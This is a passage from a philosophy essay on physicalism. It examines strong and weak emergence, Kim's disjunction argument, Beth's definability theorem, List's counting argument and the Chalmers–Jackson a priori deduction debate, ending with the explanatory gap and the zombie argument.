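McLaughlin's argument doesn't affect the example of ammonia's smell, because Broad had already supposed that the archangel knew everything about the molecule. McLaughlin wrote in 1997 that "Any mental properties that admit of functional analysis are likewise nonemergent", which leaves open whether other mental properties are emergent. Property dualists like Chalmers think that consciousness can't be functionally analyzed and that it requires extra laws much like Broad's. An a posteriori physicalist can agree that the archangel couldn't predict the smell, but hold that the physical facts fix it anyway.

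Hempel's dilemma also arises here. Butterfield (2012) points out in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* that if physicists had discovered configurational forces, they would have studied them, and people might have called them physical. So the success of quantum chemistry is evidence for physicalism only on a narrower definition of "physical", such as one that allows only two-body forces.

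### New causal powers

Philosophers now call views like Broad's "strong emergence". Jessica Wilson defines a strongly emergent property as one that depends on lower-level properties but has at least one causal power not identical to any of theirs, as Seifert (2020) explains in *The strong emergence of molecular structure*. A strongly emergent pain would not fit Shoemaker's subset account, because it would have some power that the brain state lacks, such as a power to move your arm. In *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), Wilson argues that free will is an actual case of strong emergence.

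An emergent property with a new power to move your arm seems to violate causal closure. Hendry replies in *Prospects for Strong Emergence in Chemistry* that strong emergence doesn't require anything to break the laws of physics. The laws may leave several outcomes open, and the emergent property may settle which one occurs.

This is coherent, but it helps less than it seems to, because quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to the outcomes it doesn't determine. Suppose it gives a certain neuron a 50 percent chance of firing whenever your brain is in the state it is in when you decide to wave. If the neuron fires 70 percent of the time, the quantum mechanical probability is wrong, but if it fires 50 percent of the time, there is no sign that your decision added anything.

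Hendry's own example is the structure of molecules. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen atoms, but ethanol boils at 78°C and dimethyl ether at −24°C. To describe a molecule in quantum mechanics, physicists begin with its Hamiltonian, an expression for its total energy. The Hamiltonian depends only on which nuclei and electrons are present, so it is the same for both substances, as Scerri (2024) also notes in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*. Chemists then treat the nuclei as fixed at certain positions and calculate what the electrons do. Hendry objects that they put those positions in "by hand". The exact equation allows both molecules but doesn't determine which one we have.

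If an equation allows two outcomes, that doesn't mean a law is missing. Newton's laws allow a ball to rest in either of two valleys, and which one it is in depends on where it rolled from. Similarly, the same atoms can form ethanol or dimethyl ether, depending on how they came together. The nuclei are in different places in the two molecules, so the molecules differ physically and are not a counterexample to supervenience.

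Hendry's second argument is harder to answer. The electrical forces in the exact equation favour no direction, but real molecules have definite, often lopsided shapes, and chemists introduce these shapes when they fix the positions of the nuclei. Butterfield thinks physicists can already explain how definite shapes arise, by showing that some quantities behave classically in suitable mathematical limits. Seifert adds that if Hendry's evidence counts against reduction, it counts equally against supervenience, which Hendry accepts. Hendry says only that the evidence for strong emergence in chemistry is at least as good as the evidence for reduction. Even this seems too strong, since he has found a gap in chemists' derivations but no case where a molecule does something quantum mechanics rules out.

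### Cartwright's banknote

Unlike Broad, Cartwright does not take it for granted that the laws of mechanics apply to everything that moves. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she borrows an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind blows a banknote around St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Most physicists would say that some total force F acts on the note at each moment, and that the note accelerates according to F = ma, even if nobody could do the calculation.

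Cartwright questions whether the evidence shows that F = ma holds everywhere. Physicists can calculate the force F only when a situation fits one of their models, such as two compact masses that attract each other. They have mostly tested the law in situations like these, often in laboratories where they shield the apparatus from outside influences. They have no such model of a crumpled banknote in a gusty square. They could define F as the note's mass times its acceleration, but then F = ma would be true by definition and would predict nothing. Cartwright concludes that the evidence supports mechanics only where its models fit. Elsewhere other laws may hold, or none. She calls this a patchwork of laws.

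She doubts that the laws of physics determine where the note's particles will go next, so her view threatens causal closure more directly than it threatens supervenience. Wherever the note lands, its position still depends on the positions of its particles.

Cartwright calls people who think that the basic laws hold everywhere "fundamentalists". They can answer that the note consists of the same kinds of molecules that physicists study in laboratories, and that the wind is more molecules hitting it. Shielding an apparatus removes other forces so that physicists can measure one at a time, but it doesn't make the laws hold. Experimenters can also give up control gradually, by dropping a steel ball in a vacuum, then a sheet of paper in still air, and then a sheet of paper in an increasingly turbulent wind tunnel. If mechanics stopped working at some point, they should start to find errors that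 better measurements do not reduce. Even Broad thought it "pretty well justified" to apply the law for combining forces to new cases, because physicists had verified it for wholes with very different structures.

Our inability to predict where the banknote will land doesn't support either side, because even if mechanics holds exactly, tiny differences in the gusts can greatly change where it lands. Cartwright is right that nobody has established that mechanics applies in the square. But if it holds for molecules in the wind tunnel and not in the square, something about the square must make the difference, and it is hard to think what that could be. The fundamentalist's view therefore seems more likely, though it relies on induction, as do some arguments for physicalism.

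### Weak emergence

Many scientists use "emergence" in a sense that reductionists can accept. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell on a grid is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules don't mention gliders, but anyone can work out what a glider will do from the rules.

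This is weak emergence, in which the higher-level behaviour is new or surprising but still follows from the lower-level rules. For large patterns, the deduction may be so long that Butterfield thinks it would be mad to follow it instead of studying the gliders directly. In *Emergence*, Hu (2012) also counts the patterns that survive in such games as emergent, even though the rules make them exactly predictable.

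To turn this into strong emergence, we would have to add a rule about gliders themselves, such as that every glider turns around after a hundred steps. Nobody could deduce this rule from the original rules for cells. Kent's *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (2020) describes games of this general type, in which larger structures, as well as the basic rules, affect what happens. These models are a good reason to think strong emergence is coherent, but they are not evidence that it occurs in nature.

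### Entangled particles

Quantum entanglement can look like a better case for the emergentist, because the states of the parts really do not fix the state of the whole. Take two electrons, each of which gives the result "up" or "down" when a physicist measures its spin along some axis. Write ↑↓ for "first up, second down" along the vertical axis. Here are two possible states of the pair:

State 1: (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

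State 2: (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

In both states, each electron considered by itself has a 50 percent chance of "up" along any axis, and the two electrons always give opposite results if the physicist measures both along the vertical axis. But if the physicist measures both along the same horizontal axis, they always give opposite results in state 1 and the same result in state 2. So the two pairs differ as wholes, even though their parts, considered separately, are alike.

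Butterfield agrees that this is a failure of supervenience, if the claim is that the states of wholes supervene on the separate states of their parts. But physicalists don't have to make that claim. The difference between the two pairs is a physical difference. Physicists use the same rule to combine the descriptions of any two quantum systems, so they don't need one of Broad's trans-ordinal laws to describe this difference. Physicalists do have to include the joint states of particles among the physical facts, which makes the physical world less like Lewis's grid of independent dots.

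## Does supervenience already amount to reduction?

Lewis thought that if the physical facts fix all the others, which emergentists deny, physicalists are not free to choose between a reductive and a non-reductive view. As Leuenberger (2018) notes in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, Lewis wrote that if supervenience holds, there must be some correct scheme for translating higher-level statements into lower-level ones. For Lewis, the only remaining question was whether any such scheme is "less than infinitely complex".

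Reduction in this sense requires that each higher-level property have a definition in lower-level terms. It doesn't require anyone to find that definition or to derive higher-level laws from it.

### Kim's disjunction argument

Kim argued in 1984 that strong supervenience guarantees such definitions. Let F be a higher-level property, such as being in pain, that strongly supervenes on physical properties.

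1. Every possible thing has a complete physical description, which specifies for each physical property whether the thing has it.
2. Collect the complete descriptions of all the possible things that are F, and call them M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on.
3. Join them with "or" to form one long description D: M₁ or M₂ or M₃ or ...
4. Anything that is F fits D, because its own description is in the collection.
5. Anything that fits D is F. It fits one of the Ms, so it matches some possible thing that is F in every physical respect. By strong supervenience, it must be F too.

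So in every possible world, D applies to exactly the things that are F:

□∀x (Fx ↔ Dx)

The argument relies on supervenience only in step 5. If zombies are possible, some of the descriptions in D also fit creatures that feel nothing, so D is not a definition of pain. But if strong supervenience holds, the proof is valid. Demircioglu (2011) notes in *Supervenience and Reductive Physicalism* that nobody in the debate questions it.

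The proof doesn't help us find out what pain is, because to compile D we would already have to know which of the complete physical descriptions belong to things in pain.

### Symmetry on a dot grid

The two-by-two grid is small enough for us to write out the whole of D. Write 1 for a dot and 0 for a gap, and list the top row before the bottom row. Four of the 16 pictures have left-right symmetry, so the definition of "symmetrical" is:

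00/00 or 11/00 or 00/11 or 11/11

A shorter definition picks out the same pictures: the two positions in each row match.

In a symmetrical picture on an eight-by-eight grid, the 32 positions on the left determine the 32 on the right. Each position is either filled or empty, so there are 2³² such pictures, about 4.3 billion. Each takes 64 digits to describe, and a disjunction of all the descriptions would fill about 92 million pages at 3,000 digits a page. The four words "each row mirrors itself" pick out the same pictures.

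Most properties of these pictures have no short definition. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible pictures and lists those for which it lands heads. Being on the list supervenes on the dots, since no two pictures have the same dots. But there are 2^(2⁶⁴) possible lists, a number with about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ digits. The number of different texts that fit on a billion pages has only about 6 × 10¹² digits, even with 100 characters to choose from. So almost every list is too irregular for anyone to define in a billion pages.

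Every list still has a finite definition, because the grid is finite. But if a particle's position in the physical world can vary continuously, there may be infinitely many physical ways to be in pain, and D would be infinitely long. Butterfield notes that some philosophers therefore call supervenience "infinitary reduction". In the 1970s and 1980s, many thought that sciences like psychology supervened on physics in this way, with at least one infinitely long definition.

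### Does the disjunction express a physical property?

D contains only physical terms and words like "not", "and" and "or", but it may not express a physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if properties are universals, features that different things literally share, there may be no negative or disjunctive properties at all. Even if such properties exist, they may not belong to the same science as the properties we built them from. A cat is not igneous, sedimentary or metamorphic, but we don't normally say that this gives it a geological property.

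Kim considered the objection that D is too complex and artificial to express a respectable property, and replied that a complicated expression can stand for a simple property. Demircioglu complains that Kim gave no reason to believe this, but the eight-by-eight grid provides one, since a disjunction with 4.3 billion disjuncts expresses the simple property of symmetry. Kim's reply fails for the coin-toss list, because nothing simpler than the list is available. The proof doesn't show whether pain is more like symmetry or like the coin-toss list.

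Demircioglu distinguishes two kinds of reduction. Definitional reduction requires only that higher-level properties have physical definitions, while scientific reduction also requires deriving higher-level laws. Even if Fodor is right that long disjunctions cannot appear in laws of physics, this counts only against scientific reduction. Demircioglu concludes that supervenience physicalism is a form of reductive physicalism.

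This conclusion depends on the further assumption that properties which necessarily apply to the same things are identical. Some philosophers think that having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties, even though in ordinary geometry a triangle with one must have the other. Leuenberger grants the assumption for the sake of argument, and says that reduction cannot be derived from supervenience without it.

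If goodness strongly supervenes on natural properties, then by Kim's argument some disjunction of natural descriptions applies to exactly the good things in every possible world. Frank Jackson uses this kind of reasoning to argue that goodness is a natural property. Moore, who held that it is not, could answer that goodness and the disjunctive property are two properties that always go together. Butterfield points out that Moore could give the same answer even if goodness had a short, finite definition in natural terms. A necessitation dualist can say the same about pain, and so can accept Kim's proof and remain a dualist.

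### From individuals to whole worlds

Kim's proof starts from strong supervenience, but many physicalists assert only global supervenience, the claim that the physical properties of a whole world fix the rest of its properties. Jackson and Stalnaker independently argued that this makes no difference. Stalnaker proved that global supervenience entails strong supervenience once the physical base includes every property definable from the original ones, such as living in a world where something has an atomic nucleus with 79 protons. Kim's argument then seems to apply.

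Leuenberger found a gap in this reasoning. Kim's proof works only if the properties definable from the physical ones form a set, and some collections are too big to be sets. Leuenberger proves that these properties form a set only if there is an upper limit on how many things a possible world can contain. The limit could be infinite and still exclude some worlds, because there is no largest infinite number.

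Leuenberger doubts that there is a limit. If one copy of David Lewis is possible, any number of copies would seem possible. If there were a limit, its existence would also be a strange necessary truth. We could hardly know it a priori, but it would be unlike "water is H₂O" and other standard examples of a posteriori necessities, which contain proper names or words for natural kinds. He argues that if there is no limit, some properties supervene globally without having even an infinitely long definition.

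This is a good objection to the claim that global supervenience always guarantees definitions. It is less of a problem for a reductive physicalist who is interested only in worlds that share our physics. If those worlds have a maximum size, global supervenience does guarantee definitions across them.

### Beth's theorem

Kim's definitions may be infinitely long, but in 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that supervenience sometimes guarantees a finite one. His theorem is about theories in the logician's sense, which are sets of sentences. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with properties and relations, that makes all the sentences true.

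Suppose a theory about a team has three sentences: no two people are equally tall, someone is captain, and any captain is at least as tall as everyone. The theory contains no definition of "captain", but once we know who is at least as tall as whom, only one person can be captain.

Logicians say that a theory T implicitly defines a term F by means of other terms B if any two models of T with the same objects and the same B-facts also have the same F-facts. This is a form of global supervenience, with models in place of possible worlds. T explicitly defines F if it entails a sentence of the form

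∀x (Fx ↔ φ(x))

where φ is a finite formula that contains B-terms but not F. In the example, someone is captain if and only if they are at least as tall as everyone.

An explicit definition obviously fixes which things are F. Beth proved the surprising converse, that whenever a theory implicitly defines a term, it also explicitly defines it. One proof goes like this:

1. Make a copy of T, called T*, with a new term F* wherever T has F.
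2. If the B-facts fix which things are F, then T and T* together entail that anything F is also F*.
3. By the compactness theorem, this entailment needs only finitely many of the sentences in T and T*.
4. By a result called Craig's interpolation lemma, there is a formula φ, containing only terms that T and T* share, such that T entails that anything F satisfies φ, and T* entails that anything that satisfies φ is F*. The shared terms are the B-terms.
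5. T* is just T with a different label, so T entails that anything that satisfies φ is F. The two entailments together give the definition.

So for theories of this kind, supervenience amounts to definability. Butterfield thinks that philosophers have neglected this result, although Hellman and Thompson drew attention to it in 1975. The proof sets no limit on the length of φ, and Butterfield remarks that if a definition can be a billion pages long, "nobody can be so sure that there is none!" This is a good reason not to feel certain that mental properties supervene on physical properties but have no physical definition.

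The theorem assumes that the theory is first-order, meaning that "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties. The theory must have finitely many predicates, and each of its sentences must be finitely long. Its language must also be extensional, so that replacing a term with another that applies to the same things never changes whether a sentence is true. Reports of belief break this rule. Even if all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, Ana may believe that worms have hearts without believing that they have kidneys. Finally, the F-facts must depend on the B-facts in every model of the theory, not just in some of them.

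Comparing individuals within one model is not enough either. Humberstone (1998), in *Note on Supervenience and Definability*, gives an example that can be adapted to a club. The club's members must be either exactly the teachers or exactly the cyclists, but the rules don't specify which. Ann teaches and cycles, Bob only teaches, and Cat only cycles. In either case, two people who are alike in teaching and cycling are alike in membership. But the members could be Ann and Bob or Ann and Cat, so facts about teaching and cycling don't fix who belongs. Humberstone proves that this kind of supervenience guarantees only a set of definitions, at least one of which is correct in each model.

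### Hellman and Thompson's escape

Hellman and Thompson wanted a version of physicalism in which physics determines everything, but not everything can be defined in physical terms. They avoided Beth's conclusion by denying that the physically possible structures make up the full class of models of any first-order theory.

The reason comes from arithmetic. We can add a new name c to the truths about 0, 1, 2 and so on, along with the sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on for ever. Any finite number of these sentences can be true together with the arithmetical truths, since c could be a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, they can then all be true together. So even the complete list of arithmetical truths has a model, called a non-standard model, with an extra "number" greater than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest.

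Most physical theories include arithmetic, so they have non-standard models too. Hellman and Thompson thought it reasonable not to count these as ways the world could be. If we set them aside, the physical facts may fix the higher-level facts in all the remaining structures even though no finite definition exists. Butterfield agrees.

Tarski's theorem provides an example. Give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, and let "Tr" apply to the code numbers of the true sentences. In the standard model, the meanings of "zero", "plus" and "times" determine which sentences are true, and so which numbers are Tr. But no formula of arithmetic defines Tr. If one did, we could use a technique of Gödel's to write an arithmetical sentence that is true if and only if its own code number is not Tr, and so true if and only if it is false, which is a contradiction.

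This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem. Rules that determine when Tr applies to the code numbers of actual sentences don't determine whether it applies to the extra numbers in a non-standard model. So the arithmetical facts don't fix which numbers are Tr across all models. They fix this only across standard models, and Beth's theorem doesn't cover that restricted range.

The example gives non-reductive physicalists only limited support. Tr has no finite definition in the language of arithmetic, but it does have an infinitely long one of Kim's kind, which lists the code numbers one by one. It also has a finite definition in a stronger language, such as that of set theory. And nobody thinks that truth in arithmetic is something we have to add to the numbers. Butterfield doesn't even count it as a novel property. So a property can lack a finite definition in a given language without being anything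 over and above what fixes it.

Hellman and Thompson also gave an example from physics. If two closed systems of particles match in every microscopic respect, they will pass through states of high entropy at the same times. But if the microscopic theory lacks measure theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with volumes, it cannot define entropy. Butterfield broadly accepts the example, but he thinks the basic theory of gases in equilibrium does follow from mechanics, with suitable definitions, once we allow physicists the mathematics they normally use. Entropy was undefinable in the example only because the theory's language lacked that mathematics.

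### List's counting argument

List (2019) argues in *Levels* that supervenience doesn't guarantee reducibility, even in principle. Reduction, as he understands it, would require translating every higher-level explanation into lower-level terms. For that, each higher-level sentence would need a physical sentence that is true in exactly the same circumstances.

If economics supervenes on physics, the sentence "Inflation is above 3 percent" is true in a certain set of physically possible worlds and false in the others. It is reducible only if some physical sentence is true in exactly the same worlds. List assumes that there are infinitely many physically possible worlds, since the universe could have started in infinitely many ways. He also assumes that a language has no more sentences than there are whole numbers, which is true of English and standard formal languages.

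There are then more sets of worlds than sentences. We can number the physical sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and pair each with a different world, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Consider the set of these worlds in which the paired sentence is false. No sentence is true in exactly the worlds in this set. If s₁ is true in w₁, then w₁ is outside the set, and if s₁ is false in w₁, then w₁ is in the set. The same holds for every other sentence and its paired world. List concludes that almost all sets of worlds have no physical description, and that it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if the sets that matter to the special sciences all had one.

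For example, suppose we have an infinite row of positions, each with or without a dot, and a language that can only describe particular positions and combine these descriptions with "and", "or" and "not". The arrangement of dots determines whether there is a dot somewhere in the row, but no sentence of this language is equivalent to "there is a dot somewhere". Each sentence mentions only finitely many positions, so it has the same truth value for an empty row as for a row whose only dot is at a position it doesn't mention. If we add the word "somewhere" to the language, we can express the claim.

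List is right that supervenience alone doesn't guarantee a translation. His claim that a translation would be a coincidence is much weaker. Economics has no more sentences than physics, so there are enough physical sentences for every economic one to have a translation. Economists also don't choose their concepts at random from all the sets of possible worlds. Most real numbers have no description in English, for the same reason that most sets of worlds have none, but we can describe π, √2 and every other number that anyone has ever singled out. Similarly, symmetry has a short definition even though almost all properties of pictures on an eight-by-eight grid lack one.

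Other philosophers have looked for conditions that would guarantee a translation. In *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, Dewar (2018) shows that supervenience enforces reducibility if it meets certain mathematical constraints. These come from topology for simple languages, like the one about dots, and from model theory for first-order languages. Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) modified List's framework in *Extending List's Levels*. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, List (2022) discusses two conditions that they found to be together sufficient for reducibility. The first, which List thinks is easy to satisfy, is that the two languages agree about any vocabulary they share. The second is that a single description covers both levels and the relation between them.

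List replies that this second requirement comes close to assuming that we can already state bridge laws. In many cases, such as psychology and fundamental physics, he sees no reason to assume that we can. This seems right, and Hellman and Thompson resisted the argument from Beth's theorem at the same point. Supervenience leads to finite definitions if a suitable theory captures the connection between the levels, but it doesn't by itself imply that there is such a theory.

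### Is a billion-page definition a reduction?

Nagel would have said that supervenience does not amount to reduction. Butterfield and Isham (1998), in *On the Emergence of Time in Quantum Gravity*, explain that he wanted the lower-level side of a bridge law to play a role in the lower-level theory, which rules out a long list of unrelated cases. They agree that reduction sometimes takes more than definitions, because the higher-level theory may offer explanations or ways of building models that the lower-level theory lacks. But they think these extra features vary too much for a general formal definition of "reduction". In his later paper, Butterfield uses the word for any deduction with suitable definitions, however long, and is happy for others to reserve it for short ones.

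This part of the dispute is verbal. Fodor, the best-known critic of reduction, conceded that if physics is completely general, there must be a physical predicate that applies to exactly the monetary exchanges. He wrote that an "immortal econophysicist" might find it, but he doubted that it would appear in a law. Lewis did not expect economists to use definitions of infinite length. The two need not disagree about whether "money" has a physical definition of any length, or about whether it has one that economists could use. They disagree about which of these questions matters for "reduction".

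Other parts of the dispute are substantive rather than verbal. One is the metaphysical question of whether properties that necessarily go together are identical, as Lewis needs them to be. If they are not, Moore could accept every definition that Kim's argument provides and still believe in non-natural goodness. Another is whether a finite physical definition of pain exists, which depends on which structures are physically possible and what language physicists may use.

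The most important question for scientists is whether the many physical ways of having a property share a pattern that a shorter description would capture. Someone with a complete list of the symmetrical pictures could sort any picture correctly without noticing that each row mirrors itself. Someone with a billion-page definition of money could miss a pattern in the same way. The coin-toss list, however, has no such pattern. Supervenience is compatible with both cases, so only detailed work on a particular property can show whether there is a pattern to find.

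## Must higher-level truths be deducible from physical truths?

Kim's definition of pain is useful only to someone who already knows which physical descriptions fit things in pain. A priori physicalists think an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and memory, could deduce this from the physical facts and a grasp of the concept of pain. A posteriori physicalists deny this. Howell (2015), in *The Physicalist's Tight Squeeze*, points out that the disagreement is about knowledge, since both sides hold that the physical truths necessitate all the others.

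David Chalmers and Frank Jackson both think physicalism requires higher-level truths to be deducible from physical truths. Chalmers thinks nobody could deduce the truths about consciousness, and so rejects physicalism. Jackson, who once argued against physicalism, now accepts it and thinks the deduction must be possible. In the version Jackson (2020) discusses, a rich enough physical account of a person entails a priori what that person's mental life is like.

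### What the reasoner starts with

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, give the reasoner four kinds of information:

- P: all the truths of a completed physics, including its laws.
- Q: all the truths about what everyone's experiences are like. Concepts such as red and hot seem to depend on how things look or feel.
- T: a "that's all" statement, which says that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require. Without it, the reasoner couldn't rule out angels.
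- I: who she is and what time it is now, like a "you are here" marker on a map. If the universe contains both Earth and Twin Earth, she needs to know which one she lives on.

Their claim is that if M is an ordinary truth about the natural world, such as "water boils at 100°C", then the conditional

PQTI → M

is a priori. They are inclined to say the same about money and morality, but they do not argue for that.

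Including Q lets Chalmers and Jackson avoid saying whether physics implies the truths about experience. But it also makes their claim less useful to a physicalist, who needs everything to follow without Q. If Q doesn't follow from the other information, "the stove is hot" may not follow from it either.

The deduction does not require the kind of definitions that concerned Kim and Beth. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, with no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge. They can see this by thinking about the story, even though decades of attempts to define "knowledge" have failed.

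### Deducing that water is H₂O

The deduction for water goes roughly like this:

1. From P, the reasoner calculates how large collections of H₂O molecules behave. They form a liquid at room temperature, flow downhill and collect in the low parts of the Earth's surface.
2. From P and Q together, she works out how this liquid looks and tastes to people.
3. From I, she learns that it is the liquid in her own surroundings, and from T, that no hidden extra substance is doing the same things.
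4. Her concept of water tells her what role a substance must play to be water. It must be, roughly, the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes around here.
5. H₂O plays this role, so water is H₂O. Since H₂O boils at 100°C at sea level, so does water.

Polger notes in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that nobody has carried out such a deduction in full. Chalmers and Jackson make it easier to imagine by describing a machine that stores P in a supercomputer and reproduces the experiences in Q through virtual reality. Someone who knew nothing else about the world could use the machine to look at the Pacific, taste it, and zoom in on its molecules. It is hard to think what else she would need to observe to conclude that the Pacific contains water.

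This is compatible with Kripke's view that "water is H₂O" is necessary but a posteriori. If the reasoner had been given a description of a world where the lakes contain some other substance, XYZ, she would have concluded that water is XYZ. So she can know a priori that if the world fits the description in PQTI, then water is H₂O, but she can't know a priori that water is H₂O.

### Block and Stalnaker's reply

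In 1999 Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that reduction does not work like this even for water. They doubted that anyone could analyse the concept of water well enough for step 4. Suppose we analyse it as "the waterish stuff around here", where "waterish" stands for water's familiar properties. If two different substances turned out to be waterish, it isn't clear what the analysis would imply. They argued that scientists accept that water is H₂O because the identity gives them a simpler theory and better explanations, not because it follows from what "water" means.

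In their example of "ghost heat", molecular motion does everything we expect of heat, but a nonphysical substance does all the same things at the same time. Physics doesn't rule this out. We dismiss ghost heat because the world is simpler without it, so simplicity, rather than deduction, seems to lead us to say that heat is molecular motion.

Chalmers and Jackson answer that T already rules out ghost heat. They agree that we need simplicity to justify believing T, but that is part of finding out what the world is like. Once the reasoner has that information, she can work out what heat is without appealing to simplicity again. They also agree that "water" has no perfect definition. They think that if half the lakes contained H₂O and half XYZ, we would say there were two kinds of water, and that we can tell this now by thinking about the case.

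Schwarz, in *Bridge Laws versus Descriptivism*, adds that two substances could hardly both play the whole role of water, since a glass could not be full of each at once. So if "water" simply means whatever plays that role, it follows that H₂O is water. Schwarz recognizes that a word might instead get its reference from a causal chain linking it to a substance. The reasoner would then need to know about that chain, which would make her task longer but not impossible.

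Block and Stalnaker's best objection is that when we judge whether some imaginary liquid would be water, we rely on theories and methods absorbed from our scientific culture. If so, our judgment isn't a priori.

A background belief, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple, might influence us, but Chalmers and Jackson reply that the reasoner doesn't need it as extra evidence. If we describe to her a messy world where this belief is false, she can still say what would count as water there, so the belief can't be what justifies her answer. If we describe our own world to her in full, she can work out that it is fairly simple. Experience may have helped her acquire the concept of water, but that is true of most concepts, including those in truths that everyone counts as a priori.

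### Is it the concept that does the work?

Polger thinks this exchange missed a more basic problem. The conditional "if H₂O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H₂O" sounds trivial because "waterish" contains "water". But "waterish" just abbreviates a long physical description that doesn't mention water. If we replace it with a neutral symbol, we get "if H₂O is the Ω stuff around here, then water is H₂O", which doesn't seem like something people know just from understanding the word "water".

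Chalmers and Jackson rely on the comparison with Gettier's story, where they think a grasp of the concept of knowledge is enough. Polger accepts the comparison but doubts that the concept is enough in either case, and describes four other possible sources for such judgments:

- People may rely on beliefs about the world that they have never put into words, like the beliefs of folk physics.
- They may rely on things they learned along with the concept. Someone who learns what a pixel is while a friend explains which monitor to buy also learns something about monitors.
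- They may rely on prototypes and associations, which could vary between cultures.
- They may use a general ability to judge what would happen if things were different, as Timothy Williamson suggests. Williamson notes that a few philosophers think Gettier's character does have knowledge, and that these philosophers plainly understand the word "know".

Williamson's observation is a problem for anyone who thinks that understanding a word guarantees the right verdict about it. But it is unclear how much this matters to the deduction, since the reasoner could have an ability beyond her concepts and still need no further observations. Polger allows that her knowledge might then be a priori without being purely conceptual. He thinks Chalmers and Jackson would find this position awkward, because it would commit physicalists to a strong form of rationalism.

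Polger concludes that water is a counterexample to the view that physicalism requires a priori deduction. This goes further than his argument supports. Even if Chalmers and Jackson haven't proved that the reasoner could deduce the truths about water, she might still be able to. For water to be a counterexample, Polger would have to show that she couldn't.

### Do identities earn belief by explaining things?

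Block and Stalnaker still need to say why we should believe an identity that nobody has deduced. Their answer is that it explains things. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, examines this answer with Block's example of why cooling water makes it freeze. Physicists can explain why H₂O molecules form a lattice when their mean kinetic energy falls. To turn this into an explanation of freezing, we add three identities (treating temperature, for simplicity, as mean kinetic energy):

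water = H₂O

temperature = mean molecular kinetic energy

freezing = lattice formation

Kim objected that the identities explain nothing and only let us redescribe what physicists had already explained. If freezing is lattice formation, he argued, there is no second event to explain. Block replied that explanations depend on how we describe things. Someone can know why a lattice formed without knowing why the water froze, just as she can know that a lattice formed without knowing that the water froze.

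Identity theorists often add that identities have no explanation. It seems silly to ask why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, because there is only one man. If pain is a certain brain state, it would be equally silly to ask why that brain state comes with pain.

Morris argues that identity theorists face a dilemma. If "water is H₂O" only means that a certain thing is itself, it explains nothing about freezing. If it explains freezing by letting us move from one description to another, then two identities can explain a third in the same way. For example, we can explain why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens by saying that Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne and that Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens. Morris admits that this isn't a deep explanation, since any two of these identities explain the third equally well.

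He also thinks that the identity theorist can safely admit that identities have explanations. Scientists often rely on laws that they can't yet explain, and lacking an explanation for an identity is no reason to think it false. The admission helps answer critics who say that if we can sensibly ask why pain is a brain state, the two must be distinct. This doesn't follow if we can sensibly ask such questions about any identity.

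Chalmers and Jackson argue that the identity theorist's explanation of pain has the same structure as the property dualist's, although the identity theorist believes in fewer things. Suppose that brain state B always comes with pain. An identity theorist infers that pain is B, while a property dualist infers that a basic law links the two. Each can use their extra premise to explain why someone with B is in pain, but neither can deduce that premise from physics.

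Chalmers and Jackson think other identities aren't like this. They imagine someone who agrees that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and signed it "Mark Twain", but denies that Twain ever existed. This person seems to disagree with us only about how to use a name. By contrast, someone who grants every physical fact about a brain but denies that its owner feels pain seems to disagree with us about more than words.

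### The explanatory gap

Joseph Levine had drawn attention to this difference in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), where he compared "pain is the firing of C-fibers" (nerve fibres that carry pain signals) with "heat is the motion of molecules". Once we know how moving molecules melt ice and burn skin, nothing about heat is left to explain except how it feels. But if we know everything C-fibres do, we can explain why someone pulls a hand away from a stove and says "ouch", yet why it hurts still seems mysterious. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

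Jackson makes a similar point with his story about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the physical facts about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, nobody could deduce what it is like to see red from the physical facts, since Mary already knew them.

In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine argued that the gap is a serious failing in physicalist theories but doesn't show that anything nonphysical exists.

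### The zombie argument

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, notes that several popular arguments for dualism go from a gap in what we can know to a gap in the world. The zombie argument does this as follows:

1. Even an ideal reasoner could not rule out a priori that the world is physically just as it is but that nobody is conscious. In this sense, zombies are conceivable.
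2. If something is conceivable in this sense, it is metaphysically possible.
3. So there is a possible world physically just like ours in which nobody is conscious.
4. If there is such a world, the physical facts don't fix the facts about consciousness, and physicalism is false.
5. We are conscious, so we have properties over and above our physical ones.

The last step is property dualism. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), Chalmers thinks that our world differs from the zombie world because it has extra "phenomenal" properties.

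A priori physicalists reject the first step. They think zombies seem conceivable only because nobody has reasoned far enough, just as someone who hasn't seen Euclid's proof might think there could be a largest prime number. But Euclid's proof is short and anyone can check it, and nobody has produced anything similar for consciousness.

A posteriori physicalists reject the second step, which looks false as it stands. Nobody can rule out a priori that water is XYZ, but this is impossible if Kripke is right. Chalmers replies that a world close to what we imagined is still possible, one where XYZ fills the lakes, and that we only misdescribe it when we call its XYZ "water".

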